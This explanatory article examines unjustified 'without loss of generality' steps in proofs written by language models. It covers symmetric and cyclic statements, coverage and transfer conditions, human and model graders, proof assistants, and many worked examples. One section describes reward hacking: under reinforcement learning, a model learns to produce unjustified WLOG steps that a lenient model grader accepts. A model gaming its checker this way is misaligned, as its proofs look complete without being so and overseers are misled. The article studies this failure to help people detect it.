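# Unjustified "without loss of generality" reductions in language-model proofs

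## What is a "without loss of generality" step, and who checks it in a model's proof?

In a "without loss of generality" (WLOG) reduction, the writer of a proof asserts that proving a special case is enough to prove a claim about every object of some kind. Mathematicians do this often, mostly where a symmetry of the problem turns the remaining cases into copies of the first, and language models do it too when they write proofs. The reduction just shortens the proof when the symmetry exists, but otherwise it leaves some cases unproved, although the text may still read as a complete argument.

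A theorem about all positive numbers x and y makes one assertion for each pair, and its proof must cover every pair. Often a single argument is enough because it uses nothing about x and y except that they are positive. If the argument also assumes something else, for instance that x is the smaller of the two, it covers only some of the pairs. For the rest, the writer needs either another argument or a reason why none is necessary.

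A proof that x³ + y³ ≥ x²y + xy² for all positive x and y might start "WLOG, x ≤ y". Subtracting the right side from the left gives (y − x)(y² − x²), and when x ≤ y neither factor is negative, so the difference is nonnegative. This argument uses x ≤ y, so it does not directly cover a pair such as (5, 2). The assumption still loses no generality, because swapping x and y only reorders the terms of the inequality. The claim for (5, 2) is therefore the same as the claim for (2, 5), which the argument covers.

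A statement is symmetric if every permutation of its variables leaves it unchanged. Harrison, in *Without Loss of Generality*, an article on how to carry such steps over into machine-checked mathematics, uses a three-variable example, Schur's inequality: for nonnegative a, b, c and any integer k ≥ 0,

aᵏ(a − b)(a − c) + bᵏ(b − a)(b − c) + cᵏ(c − a)(c − b) ≥ 0.

Three numbers can be ordered in six ways, and the usual proof covers only a ≤ b ≤ c. That is enough here because renaming the variables turns any order into any other and leaves the inequality unchanged. Harrison points out that "without loss of generality" can mean two things. It can be shorthand for six nearly identical proofs, of which the writer gives one, or it can be an appeal to a general logical principle by which the special case implies the general case.

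Many competition problems are cyclic, a weaker property than symmetry that is easy to mistake for it. A cyclic statement stays the same when its variables rotate in order (a becomes b, b becomes c, c becomes a), but not under every permutation. For example, a²b + b²c + c²a is cyclic, but at a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 it equals 23, and after swapping a and b it equals 25. With two variables, a rotation is a swap, so the distinction matters only with three or more. In those cases, rotation alone does not justify assuming a ≤ b ≤ c.

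### False reductions and unproved ones

Dropping a term from the earlier example gives x³ + y³ ≥ x²y, which also holds for all positive x and y but is not symmetric, since swapping x and y turns the right side into xy². Suppose a proof again starts "WLOG, x ≤ y" and then argues that x² ≤ y², so x²y ≤ y³ < x³ + y³. Every line after the first is correct, but the first is unjustified because no symmetry reduces the case x > y to the case x ≤ y. This is a false reduction, and the pairs with x > y are its discarded case. The theorem is still true, and the repair takes one line (if x > y, then x²y < x³).

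Now put a 2 in front of the right side, giving x³ + y³ ≥ 2x²y. This still holds for x ≤ y, because the difference factors as (y − x)(y² + xy − x²) and neither factor is negative. But at x = 3 and y = 2, the left side is 35 and the right side is 36. The proof opens with the same words as before and its algebra is just as sound, but the discarded case contains a counterexample. Graders of competition problems nearly always know that the theorem is true, so there is no counterexample to alert them to a missing case. The proof is still incomplete, even though the claim holds in that case.

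A valid but unproved reduction is a lesser fault, because the step is correct and only its justification is missing. Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025) give a good example in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, the second problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. It concerns a polynomial P of degree n with no repeated roots and P(0) ≠ 0. For some fixed k < n, every real polynomial of degree k that divides P has at least one zero coefficient. The task is to prove that P has a nonreal root.

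The reference solution begins by assuming, WLOG, that n = k + 1. This step reduces the problem to a smaller polynomial rather than relabeling variables, and the reader has to work a little to see why it is allowed. If all the roots of P were real, one could choose k + 1 of them and multiply the corresponding factors to get a smaller polynomial. Anything that divides this polynomial also divides P, so it inherits the hypotheses, and a contradiction for it is a contradiction for P. The reference solution spends half a sentence on this. A proof that gave no justification would be missing an explanation, but it would not have left out a case.

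### Human graders and marking schemes

Models write most of their proofs in natural language, the mixture of prose and formulas that mathematicians use, and the most trusted way to check such a proof is to have an expert read it. Ma and colleagues had five people with Putnam-level or national olympiad experience score 435 proofs on the 0-to-7 scale of the major olympiads. Three models from 2025 (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) had written the proofs for 145 competition problems.

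For each problem, the experts had a marking scheme that listed what earns or loses points. The scheme for the polynomial problem gives one point for the reduction to n = k + 1 and the setup. It caps a proof at 6 out of 7 if the reduction has no justification, and it lists "Unjustified WLOG" among the things that earn no points by themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes from reference solutions, and the experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. The experts were told to treat a scheme as a detailed reference, not a rigid checklist, so that a proof by another route could still get credit.

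More than one expert scored 41% of the proofs, and their scores on those proofs were within one point of each other 87.5% of the time, which is decent agreement for proof grading. But the missing justification in the polynomial problem loses only one point, so two graders could disagree about that step and still count as agreeing.

### Model graders and final-answer checks

Expert grading is slow and expensive, so a common substitute is a model grader, a language model that reads the proof and returns a verdict or a score. Ma and colleagues tested six models as graders. When o3 was given a reference solution and a marking scheme, its scores were within about one point of the experts' on average. When the models were given only the problem and generic instructions, o3's average error was 1.7 points and all six models scored too generously. These averages are over whole proofs and do not separately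 measure how a model grader handles a WLOG step.

A final-answer check takes even less work. It compares the answer at the end of the solution with the known one and ignores the reasoning, so it can't detect gaps in the argument. It also can't be used on the many proof problems that give the statement to be proved, because they have no separate answer to compare. One problem from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad is to find all positive integers a and b such that the greatest common divisor of aⁿ + b and bⁿ + a is the same for all sufficiently large n. The only solution is a = b = 1. Suppose a model's proof assumes, WLOG, that a and b are coprime. This assumption is unjustified, because dividing both numbers by a common factor changes the form of the two expressions. The proof can still arrive at a = b = 1, and a final-answer check would mark it correct.

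### Proof assistants

A proof assistant is software such as Lean, Isabelle or HOL Light that accepts a proof only if every step follows formally from axioms and earlier results. In Lean, a small piece of code called the kernel does the checking. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages so that a bug in one is unlikely to recur in another.

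Proof assistants such as HOL Light require a WLOG step to be proved like any other. HOL Light has a ready-made theorem for reductions of the form x ≤ y, and a user who applies it must prove that the property is symmetric in x and y and that it holds when x ≤ y. Harrison proved a three-variable version of this theorem for Schur's inequality, and the software proved the symmetry goal automatically, using the commutativity and associativity of addition and multiplication. A formal proof that tried the two-variable reduction on x³ + y³ ≥ 2x²y would stop at the symmetry goal, which is false because the pair (2, 3) satisfies the inequality and (3, 2) does not.

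So a proof assistant will reject a false reduction, but only if someone has put the argument into formal language, which takes most of the effort. Ma and colleagues call automatic translation from prose brittle and extremely challenging, and symmetry can be tedious to formalise even when it is obvious on paper. Harrison quotes the mathematician Thomas Hales, who needed nearly a hundred lemmas to show that the symmetries in his proof preserved all the relevant structures.

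The formal proof can also differ from the written one. In September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow, with Lean code alongside the paper. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the code does not match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution. But Lean checks only the code, so the written proof could still contain a false reduction even if Lean accepts the code.

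### When the verdict becomes a reward

Developers use graders to train models as well as to mark their work. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a checker gives each attempt a numerical reward, and training makes the kinds of attempt that earn high rewards more frequent. For problems with a known answer, the final-answer check can supply the reward. For proofs in prose, the obvious candidate is a model grader, and the model is then rewarded for any proof that passes, including flawed ones. If the grader tends to accept a confident "WLOG" without testing the symmetry, training makes such steps more common. This is a case of reward hacking, in which a model's reward goes up because its outputs exploit weaknesses in the checker and not because it does the task better, and it can happen without any intention to deceive.

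### How much there is to check

Models now write mathematics much faster than experts can read it, which limits how well experts can guard against a lenient model grader. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 research problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day. A sign error had invalidated the argument in one, and the other two depended on it. OpenAI also revised fourteen others to correct arguments, clarify conditions or repair proofs, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026).

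OpenAI estimates that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Expert review of a major result typically takes months or years, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, and many of these papers are more than 100 pages long.

Proof assistants do part of the checking. About 42% of the main results have a Lean formalisation, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An earlier count, in Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026), was 127 of the 372 problems, or about a third. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) pointed out in *On mass-produced math* that, four days after the release, no one had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original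 problems. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to prove correct or repairable. He also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and is concerned about the more than half that have no Lean verification.

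## When is such a reduction legitimate?

A WLOG reduction proves the general claim if it meets two conditions, coverage and transfer. To state them, write the claim as "for every x, H(x) implies C(x)", where H is the hypothesis and C is the conclusion, and let N be the set of objects in the special case. For x³ + y³ ≥ x²y + xy², the objects are pairs of numbers, H is the condition that both are positive, C is the inequality, and N is the set of pairs with x ≤ y. The writer also needs a set of allowed transformations, which here are swapping the two numbers and leaving them unchanged.

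- Coverage: for every x that satisfies H, some allowed transformation t takes x into N.
- Transfer: for this t, H(x) implies H(t(x)), and C(t(x)) implies C(x).

Suppose the writer has proved the special case, so that C holds for every member of N that satisfies H. Take any x that satisfies H.

1. By coverage, there is an allowed transformation t with t(x) in N.
2. H(x) holds, so by the first half of transfer, H(t(x)) holds too.
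3. Since t(x) is in N and satisfies H, the special case gives C(t(x)).
4. By the second half of transfer, C(x) follows.

The argument uses nothing about x except H(x), so the claim holds for every x. The hypothesis has to carry over from x to t(x), and the conclusion has to carry back from t(x) to x. The transformation t may differ from one x to the next, and it doesn't have to be reversible.

Symmetry justifies "WLOG, x ≤ y" only if swapping x and y preserves both the hypothesis and the conclusion. The hypothesis is easy to overlook because the conclusion is usually the formula on display. For example, the claim that xy ≤ 1 for all positive x and y with x + 2y = 3 has a symmetric conclusion but an asymmetric hypothesis. If x ≤ y, then 3x ≤ x + 2y = 3, so x ≤ 1 and 1 − xy = (1 − x)(2 − x)/2 ≥ 0. But the claim is false in general, since x = 3/2 and y = 3/4 satisfy the hypothesis and their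 product is 9/8. Swapping these values gives x + 2y = 15/4, which violates the hypothesis, so the proof for x ≤ y doesn't cover this counterexample.

A reduction can fail to cover every case because it leaves out ties. Renaming the variables cannot put the values 1, 1, 2 into strict order, which is why the Art of Problem Solving wiki, a reference site for competition students, warns against "WLOG, let a > b > c" when a could equal b or c.

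### Six proofs or one principle

Harrison's two readings of the phrase, as six similar proofs or as one general principle, need different justifications. On the first reading, the writer must be able to produce the other five proofs. Schmoetten, Palmer and Fleuriot did this for one theorem in *Formalising Geometric Axioms for Minkowski Spacetime and Without-Loss-of-Generality Theorems* (2022), which formalises John Schutz's axioms for the spacetime of special relativity in Isabelle. Schutz had proved one of three orderings and argued that the others follow by cyclically interchanging the symbols. Schmoetten and colleagues copied the proof and replaced the variable names.

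Harrison objects that such copying is clumsy and inefficient, and arguably not what the phrase is meant to convey. It is also impossible in some proofs because there may be infinitely many cases, as Harrison pointed out in a 2009 talk on the same material.

To apply HOL Light's two-variable theorem to a claim of the form "H implies C", one must prove that the whole implication is symmetric in the two variables, so the proof of symmetry has to deal with the hypothesis as well as the conclusion. The theorem needs no separate premise for coverage, because any two real numbers x and y satisfy x ≤ y or y ≤ x.

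The three-variable theorem, which Harrison proved for Schur's inequality, has two premises:

- P(x, y, z) implies both P(y, x, z) and P(x, z, y);
- P(x, y, z) holds whenever x ≤ y ≤ z.

It follows that P holds for all x, y and z. The symmetry premise covers only two rearrangements of the variables, swapping the first two and swapping the last two, but these are enough.

Harrison also gives a general theorem, in which N is the set of "nice" representatives. Suppose that for every x, some allowed transformation f makes f(x) nice, and that P(f(x)) is equivalent to P(x) for every allowed f. Then proving P for every x is equivalent to proving it for every nice x. Transfer requires only that P(f(x)) imply P(x), but proving the equivalence usually takes no extra work when the transformations are symmetries, because each has an inverse that is also allowed.

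Such reductions are especially useful in geometry. To prove that the angles of a triangle ABC add up to 180 degrees, one can assume that A is the origin of the coordinate system. Moving A to the origin shifts the whole triangle, and the angles stay the same because they depend only on the differences between the points. A could have been in infinitely many other places, so nobody could write out those cases one by one.

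The concepts in a statement determine which transformations are allowed. Rotations and reflections both preserve lengths and angles. But a reflection can change the sign of the cross product of two vectors, so a statement about cross products may allow only rotations. If a statement concerns only which points lie on which lines, even a shear is allowed, although it distorts lengths and angles.

Harrison's tactics mostly use a variant in which the special case is a claim about a different property P′. This helps, for instance, when all the points of a three-dimensional problem lie in the plane z = 0. The reduced problem is then about points with two coordinates, so it isn't literally a case of the original.

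*Mathematical foundations for symmetric programming and reasoning* (Kammar and Pretnar, 2026) extends the idea from proofs to programs. One of its examples is the game 2048, in which the player slides numbered tiles left, right, up or down. A programmer can write the code only for sliding left. For any other direction, the program rotates the board until that direction points left, slides the tiles, and rotates the board back.

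Kammar and Pretnar's construction has three ingredients: the symmetries, a "canoniser" that picks a symmetry to bring each input into the special form, and a "core function" that handles the special form. The canoniser provides coverage, and rotating the board back corresponds to carrying the conclusion back from t(x) to x. They remark that writers typically spell out only the special form and the core function in a WLOG argument. Readers must then work out which symmetry the writer had in mind before they can check coverage and transfer.

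### Schur's inequality

The sum in Schur's inequality is

aᵏ(a − b)(a − c) + bᵏ(b − a)(b − c) + cᵏ(c − a)(c − b).

The special case a ≤ b ≤ c meets the coverage condition because swapping the first two entries and swapping the last two are enough to produce all six orders of a triple. Starting from (a, b, c) and alternating the two swaps gives (b, a, c), (b, c, a), (c, b, a), (c, a, b) and (a, c, b). For example, (3, 1, 2) becomes (1, 3, 2) and then (1, 2, 3).

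The hypothesis carries over because three nonnegative numbers stay nonnegative in any order. For the conclusion, swapping a and b exchanges the first two terms of the sum and only reorders two factors in the third. Swapping b and c exchanges the last two terms and leaves the first term's value unchanged. The sum is therefore the same after any sequence of these swaps.

What remains is the case a ≤ b ≤ c. The middle term, bᵏ(b − a)(b − c), is zero or negative there, so one can't just add up three nonnegative terms. Harrison's proof regroups the sum as

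(c − b)[cᵏ(c − a) − bᵏ(b − a)] + aᵏ(c − a)(b − a).

Since b ≤ c, we have cᵏ ≥ bᵏ and c − a ≥ b − a. All four quantities are nonnegative, so the bracket is nonnegative. The factor c − b multiplying the bracket is also nonnegative, as is every factor of the last product. For example, when a = 1, b = 2, c = 3 and k = 1, the original terms are 2, −2 and 6, and the regrouped terms are 4 and 2. Both sets add up to 6.

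This argument uses the hypothesis that the numbers are nonnegative as well as their order. With k = 1, the sum at (−1, 0, 0) is −1, even though those numbers are in order. So the reduction must produce a triple that is both ordered and nonnegative. *Wlog* (Unruh, 2025) introduces an Isabelle command for WLOG steps. It redoes the proof of Schur's inequality and explicitly lists a ≥ 0, b ≥ 0 and c ≥ 0 as facts to keep after the reduction.

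### A second reduction after the first

Proofs often contain more than one WLOG step. After the first, the remaining claim is only about members of N, so "x is in N" is now part of the hypothesis. By the transfer condition, any transformation used in a later WLOG step must also preserve this condition.

Suppose a statement in a, b and c is symmetric and the proof begins "WLOG, a is the largest". Swapping b and c doesn't affect this assumption, so the proof may also assume b ≥ c. If the statement is only cyclic, the proof can still assume that a is the largest, because rotating the variables can bring the largest number into a's place. But it can't then assume b ≥ c without loss of generality, because swapping b and c can change the value of a cyclic expression, and any further rotation would move the largest number out of a's place. The proof therefore has to treat a ≥ b ≥ c and a ≥ c ≥ b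 separately.

An expression can also look only cyclic when it is fully symmetric. For example, swapping a and b in ab + bc + ca only reorders the terms. In a Lean community chat thread (Rodriguez, Baksys et al., 2022), Reid Barton asked whether an inequality wasn't just cyclic, and how its proof had got to a ≤ b ≤ c. Yaël Dillies replied that expanding the terms showed it was symmetric.

Sometimes a proof needs only cyclic symmetry. In *USAMO 2025 Solution Notes*, Chen (2025) takes a set of points in the plane and joins two of them if the disk with those points as the ends of a diameter contains no other point of the set. To show that no two of these segments cross, he supposes that ac and bd do. Then a, b, c and d are the corners of a convex quadrilateral, in that order. Its angles add up to 360 degrees, so at least one is 90 degrees or more, and Chen assumes WLOG that it is the one at a.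 Then a lies in the disk with diameter bd, which contradicts the rule for joining b and d. The assumption is legitimate because rotating the labels at most swaps the two diagonals, which the set-up treats alike. The proof singles out only one corner, so it doesn't need to order the others.

Several cases may remain even after a proof uses all the available symmetry. Schmoetten and colleagues had to prove that if two intervals on a path intersect, their intersection is an interval. Four distinct endpoints have 24 possible orders. Swapping the ends of either interval, or swapping the two intervals, sorts these orders into three groups of eight, in which the intervals are disjoint, partly overlap, or are nested. No relabeling turns one of these cases into another, so N has to contain all three. In a related theorem about the bounds of two sets, the same approach leaves three cases for distinct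 bounds and seven degenerate cases, where some of the bounds coincide.

A statement can also have more than one kind of symmetry. If three objects are each red or blue, two of them must have the same colour, and the standard proof assumes WLOG that the first is red. Kammar and Pretnar point out that a second WLOG is possible within this case. Exchanging the colours is no longer allowed, because it would turn the first object blue, but swapping the second and third objects still is. So if those two have different colours, one may assume that the second is red and so matches the first.

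Harrison uses up the symmetries of space in this way, a few at a time. In his example, the goal is to find points in a given plane at distance a from one given point of the plane and distance b from another. He first moves the plane to z = 0 and drops the third coordinate. Then he shifts the plane so that one of the given points becomes the origin. This rules out any further shift, but he can still rotate about the origin to put the other point on an axis.

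The order of two reductions can change how the second must be justified. Multiplying x and y by the same positive number multiplies both sides of x³ + y³ ≥ x²y + xy² by the same factor, so a proof may assume that y = 1. This is still legitimate after "WLOG, x ≤ y", since scaling doesn't change which number is smaller. If the proof assumes y = 1 first, swapping x and y takes (x, 1) to (1, x) and breaks that assumption. The proof can still assume x ≤ 1, but it must justify this with a swap followed by a rescaling, which takes (x, 1) to (1/x, 1).

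SAT solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical formulas, face the same kind of problem. They can add a constraint that excludes some symmetric copies of a possible solution, a technique called symmetry breaking. If they then find no solution, they must certify that the original formula has none. According to *The strength of the dominance rule* (2024), it is an open question how well DRAT, a widely used format for such certificates, can handle this reasoning, especially for more than one symmetry. A newer system has tools for quite general symmetry breaking.

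### Reductions that use no symmetry

A valid WLOG step can also set aside a case that is easy to prove separately, even if it isn't equivalent to the remaining cases. Unruh's example is the theorem that for a nonzero complex number c, exactly n complex numbers z satisfy zⁿ = c. His proof assumes WLOG that n > 0. The case n = 0 can't be transformed into a case with positive n, so it needs its own proof. In effect, the step is a case distinction in which one case takes a line to prove. Unruh prefers the WLOG form because it keeps the trivial case from cluttering the main proof.

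That line still has to be right. When n = 0, the equation becomes 1 = c, which holds for every z if c = 1 and for no z otherwise. Isabelle assigns size 0 to infinite sets as well as to the empty set, so the formal theorem is true in both cases. On paper, the theorem would be false for c = 1, because the equation has infinitely many solutions, not zero. Unruh's explanation of the step mentions only the infinite set and omits the case c ≠ 1, but Isabelle checked the full proof.

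The omitted case may even be the one that needs the hypothesis. On the site Cut-the-Knot, Bogomolny shows that no right triangle has three Fibonacci numbers as its sides. In the Fibonacci sequence 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, ..., each number after the first two is the sum of the two before it. He calls the sides F_m, F_n and F_p and assumes WLOG that m < n < p, which omits the case of equal indices. Then F_m + F_n is at most F_(n+1), which is at most F_p, so the two shorter sides together are no longer than the longest, and there is no triangle, right-angled or not.

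Renaming the sides justifies the order m ≤ n ≤ p but can't exclude equal indices. The argument for distinct indices never uses the right angle, and without a right angle the claim is false, since there is a triangle with sides 2, 2 and 3. Bogomolny's reduction is valid, but its proof is missing a step. A right triangle with two equal sides has a hypotenuse √2 times as long as those sides, so its three sides can't all be whole numbers.

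Another kind of reduction replaces an object with a smaller one. In Problem 2 of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad, every real divisor of degree k of the polynomial P, which has degree n, has a zero coefficient, and the task is to show that P has a nonreal root. Chen reduces this to the case n = k + 1 in one sentence. *The Inferences We Make Along the Way*, a blog post on how language models handle proofs, gives the argument at length, which fits the two conditions well.

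Suppose that all the roots of P are real, and let Q be the product of k + 1 of P's linear factors. Q has real coefficients and degree k + 1, so the special case covers it. The hypothesis still holds for Q, because every divisor of Q also divides P, and the roots of Q are distinct and nonzero like those of P. Any nonreal root of Q is also a root of P, so proving the conclusion for Q proves it for P.

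This transformation can't be undone, because many different polynomials P have the same factor Q. But the proof only needs the hypothesis to pass from P to Q and the conclusion to pass from Q to P. Replacing P by a multiple of P would not be allowed, because the multiple has additional divisors, and some of those might have no zero coefficient. The reduction also needs the assumption of real roots. If P had the roots i and −i and the selection included only one of them, Q would not have real coefficients.

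The rest of Chen's proof depends on this reduction. When n = k + 1, the divisors of degree k are, up to constant factors, the n polynomials obtained by removing one factor from P. Each has a zero coefficient that is neither the leading nor the constant one, which leaves n − 2 possible positions. Two of the n polynomials must therefore have a zero coefficient in the same position. Chen calls these two P₁ and P₂, which is a second WLOG step. It is valid because the numbering of the roots is arbitrary, and assuming n = k + 1 doesn't change that.

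Let R be the polynomial that remains when both factors, x + r₁ and x + r₂, are removed from P, and let bⱼ be the coefficient of xʲ in R. If P₁ and P₂ both have a zero coefficient at xʲ, then

r₁bⱼ + bⱼ₋₁ = 0 and r₂bⱼ + bⱼ₋₁ = 0.

Since r₁ and r₂ are different, bⱼ and bⱼ₋₁ are both zero. A polynomial with two consecutive zero coefficients can't have only distinct real roots. If R did, then by Rolle's theorem so would each of its derivatives, but its (j − 1)th derivative has a double root at 0. So R has a nonreal root, and so does P. Without the reduction to n = k + 1, two divisors with a zero in the same position might differ in several factors, and this cancellation would not be available.

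A proof can also do without the reduction. Bajnok, Berman and Treviño show in *Report on the 54th Annual USA Mathematical Olympiad* that a real polynomial of degree d with d distinct, nonzero real roots has a divisor of degree d − 1 with no zero coefficients. If all the roots of P were real, applying this n − k times, removing one root each time, would give a divisor of degree k with no zero coefficients, which the hypothesis rules out. Chen can keep any k + 1 roots, whereas here the coefficients determine which root can be removed at each step. Both proofs depend on the fact that a divisor of a divisor of P also divides P.

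## Which cases does a false reduction discard?

A false reduction discards objects for which coverage or transfer fails. Coverage fails when no allowed transformation takes the object into the special case. Transfer fails when one does, but proving the claim there doesn't prove it for the original object. The examples below are invented unless a source is named. Most of the invented claims are false, because the gap is easier to see when the discarded case contains a counterexample.

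### Ordering a cyclic statement

Take the claim that all positive a, b and c satisfy

a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca².

The left side minus the right side factors as (a − b)(b − c)(a − c). If a proof starts with "WLOG, a ≥ b ≥ c", none of the three factors is negative, so the proof can end there. But the inequality fails at (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3), where the left side is 23 and the right side is 25.

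The difference is nonnegative for a ≥ b ≥ c and for the two rotations of that order, b ≥ c ≥ a and c ≥ a ≥ b. In the other three orders it is negative unless two of the numbers are equal, in which case it is zero. The proof therefore discards those three orders, where every triple of distinct numbers is a counterexample.

Which condition fails depends on the transformations the writer has in mind. If all permutations are allowed, coverage holds because any triple can be sorted, but transfer fails because a swap reverses the inequality. If only rotations are allowed, transfer holds, but coverage fails because no rotation puts (1, 2, 3) into decreasing order.

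A proof may still assume that a is the largest if it then checks both a ≥ b ≥ c and a ≥ c ≥ b. The second check would show that the claim is false, because the triple (3, 1, 2), a rotation of (1, 2, 3), again gives 23 against 25.

Another option is to rotate the middle number into b's place, which sometimes settles both remaining orders at once. For example, nonnegative numbers with a + b + c = 3 satisfy

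a²b + b²c + c²a + abc ≤ 4.

If b lies between a and c, then c(b − a)(b − c) ≤ 0, which rearranges to b²c + c²a ≤ bc² + abc. So the left side of the claim is at most a²b + bc² + 2abc = b(a + c)². The numbers b, (a + c)/2 and (a + c)/2 add up to 3, so their product is at most 1, and b(a + c)² is at most 4. The proof works whether a or c is larger.

People also misjudge cyclic symmetry in print. Cut the Knot's *An Easy Cyclic Inequality And a Remark* discusses a 2017 problem from *Crux Mathematicorum*, to show that a/(a + b) + b/(b + c) + c/(c + a) lies between 1 and 2 for positive a, b and c. The lower bound reduces to a²b + b²c + c²a + abc ≥ 0 and the upper bound to a²c + c²b + b²a + abc ≥ 0. A published remark, probably by the problem editors, claimed that these two inequalities differ only by a cyclic shift. But a cyclic shift leaves each inequality unchanged, and their left-hand sides are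 different expressions, equal to 29 and 31 at (a, b, c) = (1, 2, 3).

The editors are still right that the two bounds are equivalent. Exchanging b and c turns one inequality into the other, so if one holds for every positive triple, the other does too. One solution on Cut the Knot uses the exchange correctly. It proves that the sum of fractions is at least 1 for every triple, then exchanges b and c to show that a companion sum is also at least 1. The two sums add up to 3, so neither can exceed 2. A writer may always rename the variables in a theorem that already covers every triple, even if the theorem is not symmetric.

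### When the discarded order is the hard one

The inequality that Reid Barton questioned in the Lean chat turned out to be only cyclic after all. Baksys (2022), in *wlog timeouts*, wanted to assume a ≤ b ≤ c in a proof of

a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0,

and gave Lean's wlog command all six permutations of the variables. The command timed out, so it neither accepted nor rejected the symmetry. Barton expanded the terms and found a³b + b³c + c³a plus symmetric terms, and Yaël Dillies withdrew the claim that the expression was symmetric.

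Baksys had left out some assumptions that the inequality needs. If a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, it is Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad. Exchanging a and b changes the value of the left side, and the original value minus the new one is

(a + b + c)(a − b)(b − c)(a − c).

For a ≤ b ≤ c this is zero or negative, so the increasing order gives the smaller of the two values. Sorting the three sides into increasing order never makes the left side larger, so if the inequality holds after sorting, it also held before. This makes "WLOG, a ≤ b ≤ c" a valid reduction even though the statement isn't symmetric. A proof would have to include this argument, since an appeal to symmetry would be wrong.

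"WLOG, a ≥ b ≥ c" has no such justification, and it makes the problem much easier. The average of the two values is half of

ab(a − b)² + bc(b − c)² + ca(c − a)²,

which is never negative. For a ≥ b ≥ c the left side is at least this average, so the inequality holds for any positive numbers in that order, whether or not they are the sides of a triangle. But for a = 1, b = 4 and c = 6, which are not, the left side is −24. The false reduction discards exactly the orders in which the proof needs the triangle condition. A reader could notice this without testing any symmetry, because the proof would never use one of the hypotheses.

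A harder example appears in RI Math Core's *Heuristics for Inequalities* (2018), a handout for competition training. All real a, b and c satisfy

(a² + b² + c²)² ≥ 3(a³b + b³c + c³a).

The handout calls this inequality extremely difficult because the two sides are equal not only at a = b = c but also when a, b and c are in the ratio sin²(4π/7) : sin²(2π/7) : sin²(π/7), or roughly 0.95 : 0.61 : 0.19. Every bound used in a proof must also hold with equality at that second point, which rules out most standard methods.

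Suppose that a proof for nonnegative numbers starts "WLOG, a ≤ b ≤ c". In that order a³b + b³c + c³a is at most ab³ + bc³ + ca³, so it is enough to prove the inequality with the average of these two sums on the right. The left side minus the new right side is then half of

(a − b)²(a² − ab + b²) + (b − c)²(b² − bc + c²) + (c − a)²(c² − ca + a²),

and no term of this is negative. The theorem is true and the algebra is correct, but the odd equality case is in decreasing order, among the cases that the proof discards. What remains is a routine exercise. The handout's advice that a proof must account for every equality case would catch the mistake, since the last expression is zero only if all three numbers are equal.

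A proof can make the same mistake without the words "without loss of generality" by citing a theorem that needs full symmetry. Muirhead's inequality compares two sums over all permutations of the variables and shows that the one with more unequal exponents is at least as large. Chen (2014), in *A Brief Introduction to Olympiad Inequalities*, points out that it gives

2(a³ + b³ + c³) ≥ a²b + a²c + b²c + b²a + c²a + c²b

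but not a³ + b³ + c³ ≥ a²b + b²c + c²a, which is true but needs a different proof. Zhao (2008), in *Inequalities*, tells olympiad trainees never to use Muirhead when an inequality is only cyclic. If the theorem did apply to cyclic sums, it would prove a²b + b²c + c²a ≥ ab² + bc² + ca² and also the reverse, since both sides have the exponents 2, 1 and 0.

### Strict orders and lost ties

A model might try to prove the false claim that x² + y² > 2xy for all real x and y by writing "WLOG, x > y" and concluding that (x − y)² > 0. The claim is symmetric in x and y, so the argument also works when x < y. But swapping two equal numbers changes nothing, so the reduction discards the pairs with x = y, which are all counterexamples.

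According to the Art of Problem Solving wiki, graders take off points for assuming a strict order when the variables could be equal. How serious the omission is depends on the statement. If the claim is a non-strict inequality between polynomials, such as x² + y² ≥ 2xy, the tied cases follow by continuity, because tied values are limits of distinct ones and a non-strict inequality still holds in the limit. A strict inequality may not, and for statements about whole numbers there is usually no limit to take. Even where continuity would work, a writer who uses it has to say so, and it is simpler to assume "x ≥ y" from the start.

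Kammar and Pretnar avoid the problem by calling a tuple sorted if, whenever one entry is strictly smaller than another, the smaller one comes first. This definition puts no condition on equal entries, so (1, 1, 2) counts as sorted and every tuple has a permutation that sorts it.

Their example of a binary search tree, a data structure that keeps smaller keys to the left of each node and larger ones to the right, also has a tie. The program needs insertion code only for the left side, because it flips the tree if the new key is strictly larger than the root's. The left-side code must then handle a key equal to the root's as well as smaller keys. A programmer who wrote "WLOG, the new key is smaller" would have no code for a repeated key, and flipping the tree wouldn't help, because the two keys would still be equal.

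A reduction that uses a sign change can miss the case where x and −x tie, which is x = 0. Replacing x by −x makes any negative number positive but leaves 0 unchanged. Assuming "WLOG, x > 0" would therefore let a proof conclude that x² > 0 for every real x, even though the discarded case, x = 0, is a counterexample.

### Variables that already have different roles

Two variables may be interchangeable at the start of a proof but not later. Let a, b and c be positive whole numbers with no common factor and a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Exactly one of a and b is even, and a proof may assume WLOG that it is a, but after that a and b are no longer interchangeable.

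Now suppose the proof has already defined a as the shorter leg. Adding "WLOG, a is even" then appears to prove that the shorter leg is always even, which is true for 8, 15 and 17 but not for 3, 4 and 5. Each assumption is harmless alone, but if the shorter leg is odd, swapping a and b to make a even would make a the longer leg. The reduction therefore discards the triples whose shorter leg is odd, all of which are counterexamples to that claim.

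A definition can also give the variables different roles. A proof about the greatest common divisor of a and b may assume a ≥ b because their order doesn't matter, but it does matter for the remainder when a is divided by b. Suppose the claim is that this remainder, r, is always less than a/2. A proof that assumes "WLOG, a ≥ b" can argue that b goes into a at least once, so a ≥ b + r, and since r < b, a > 2r.

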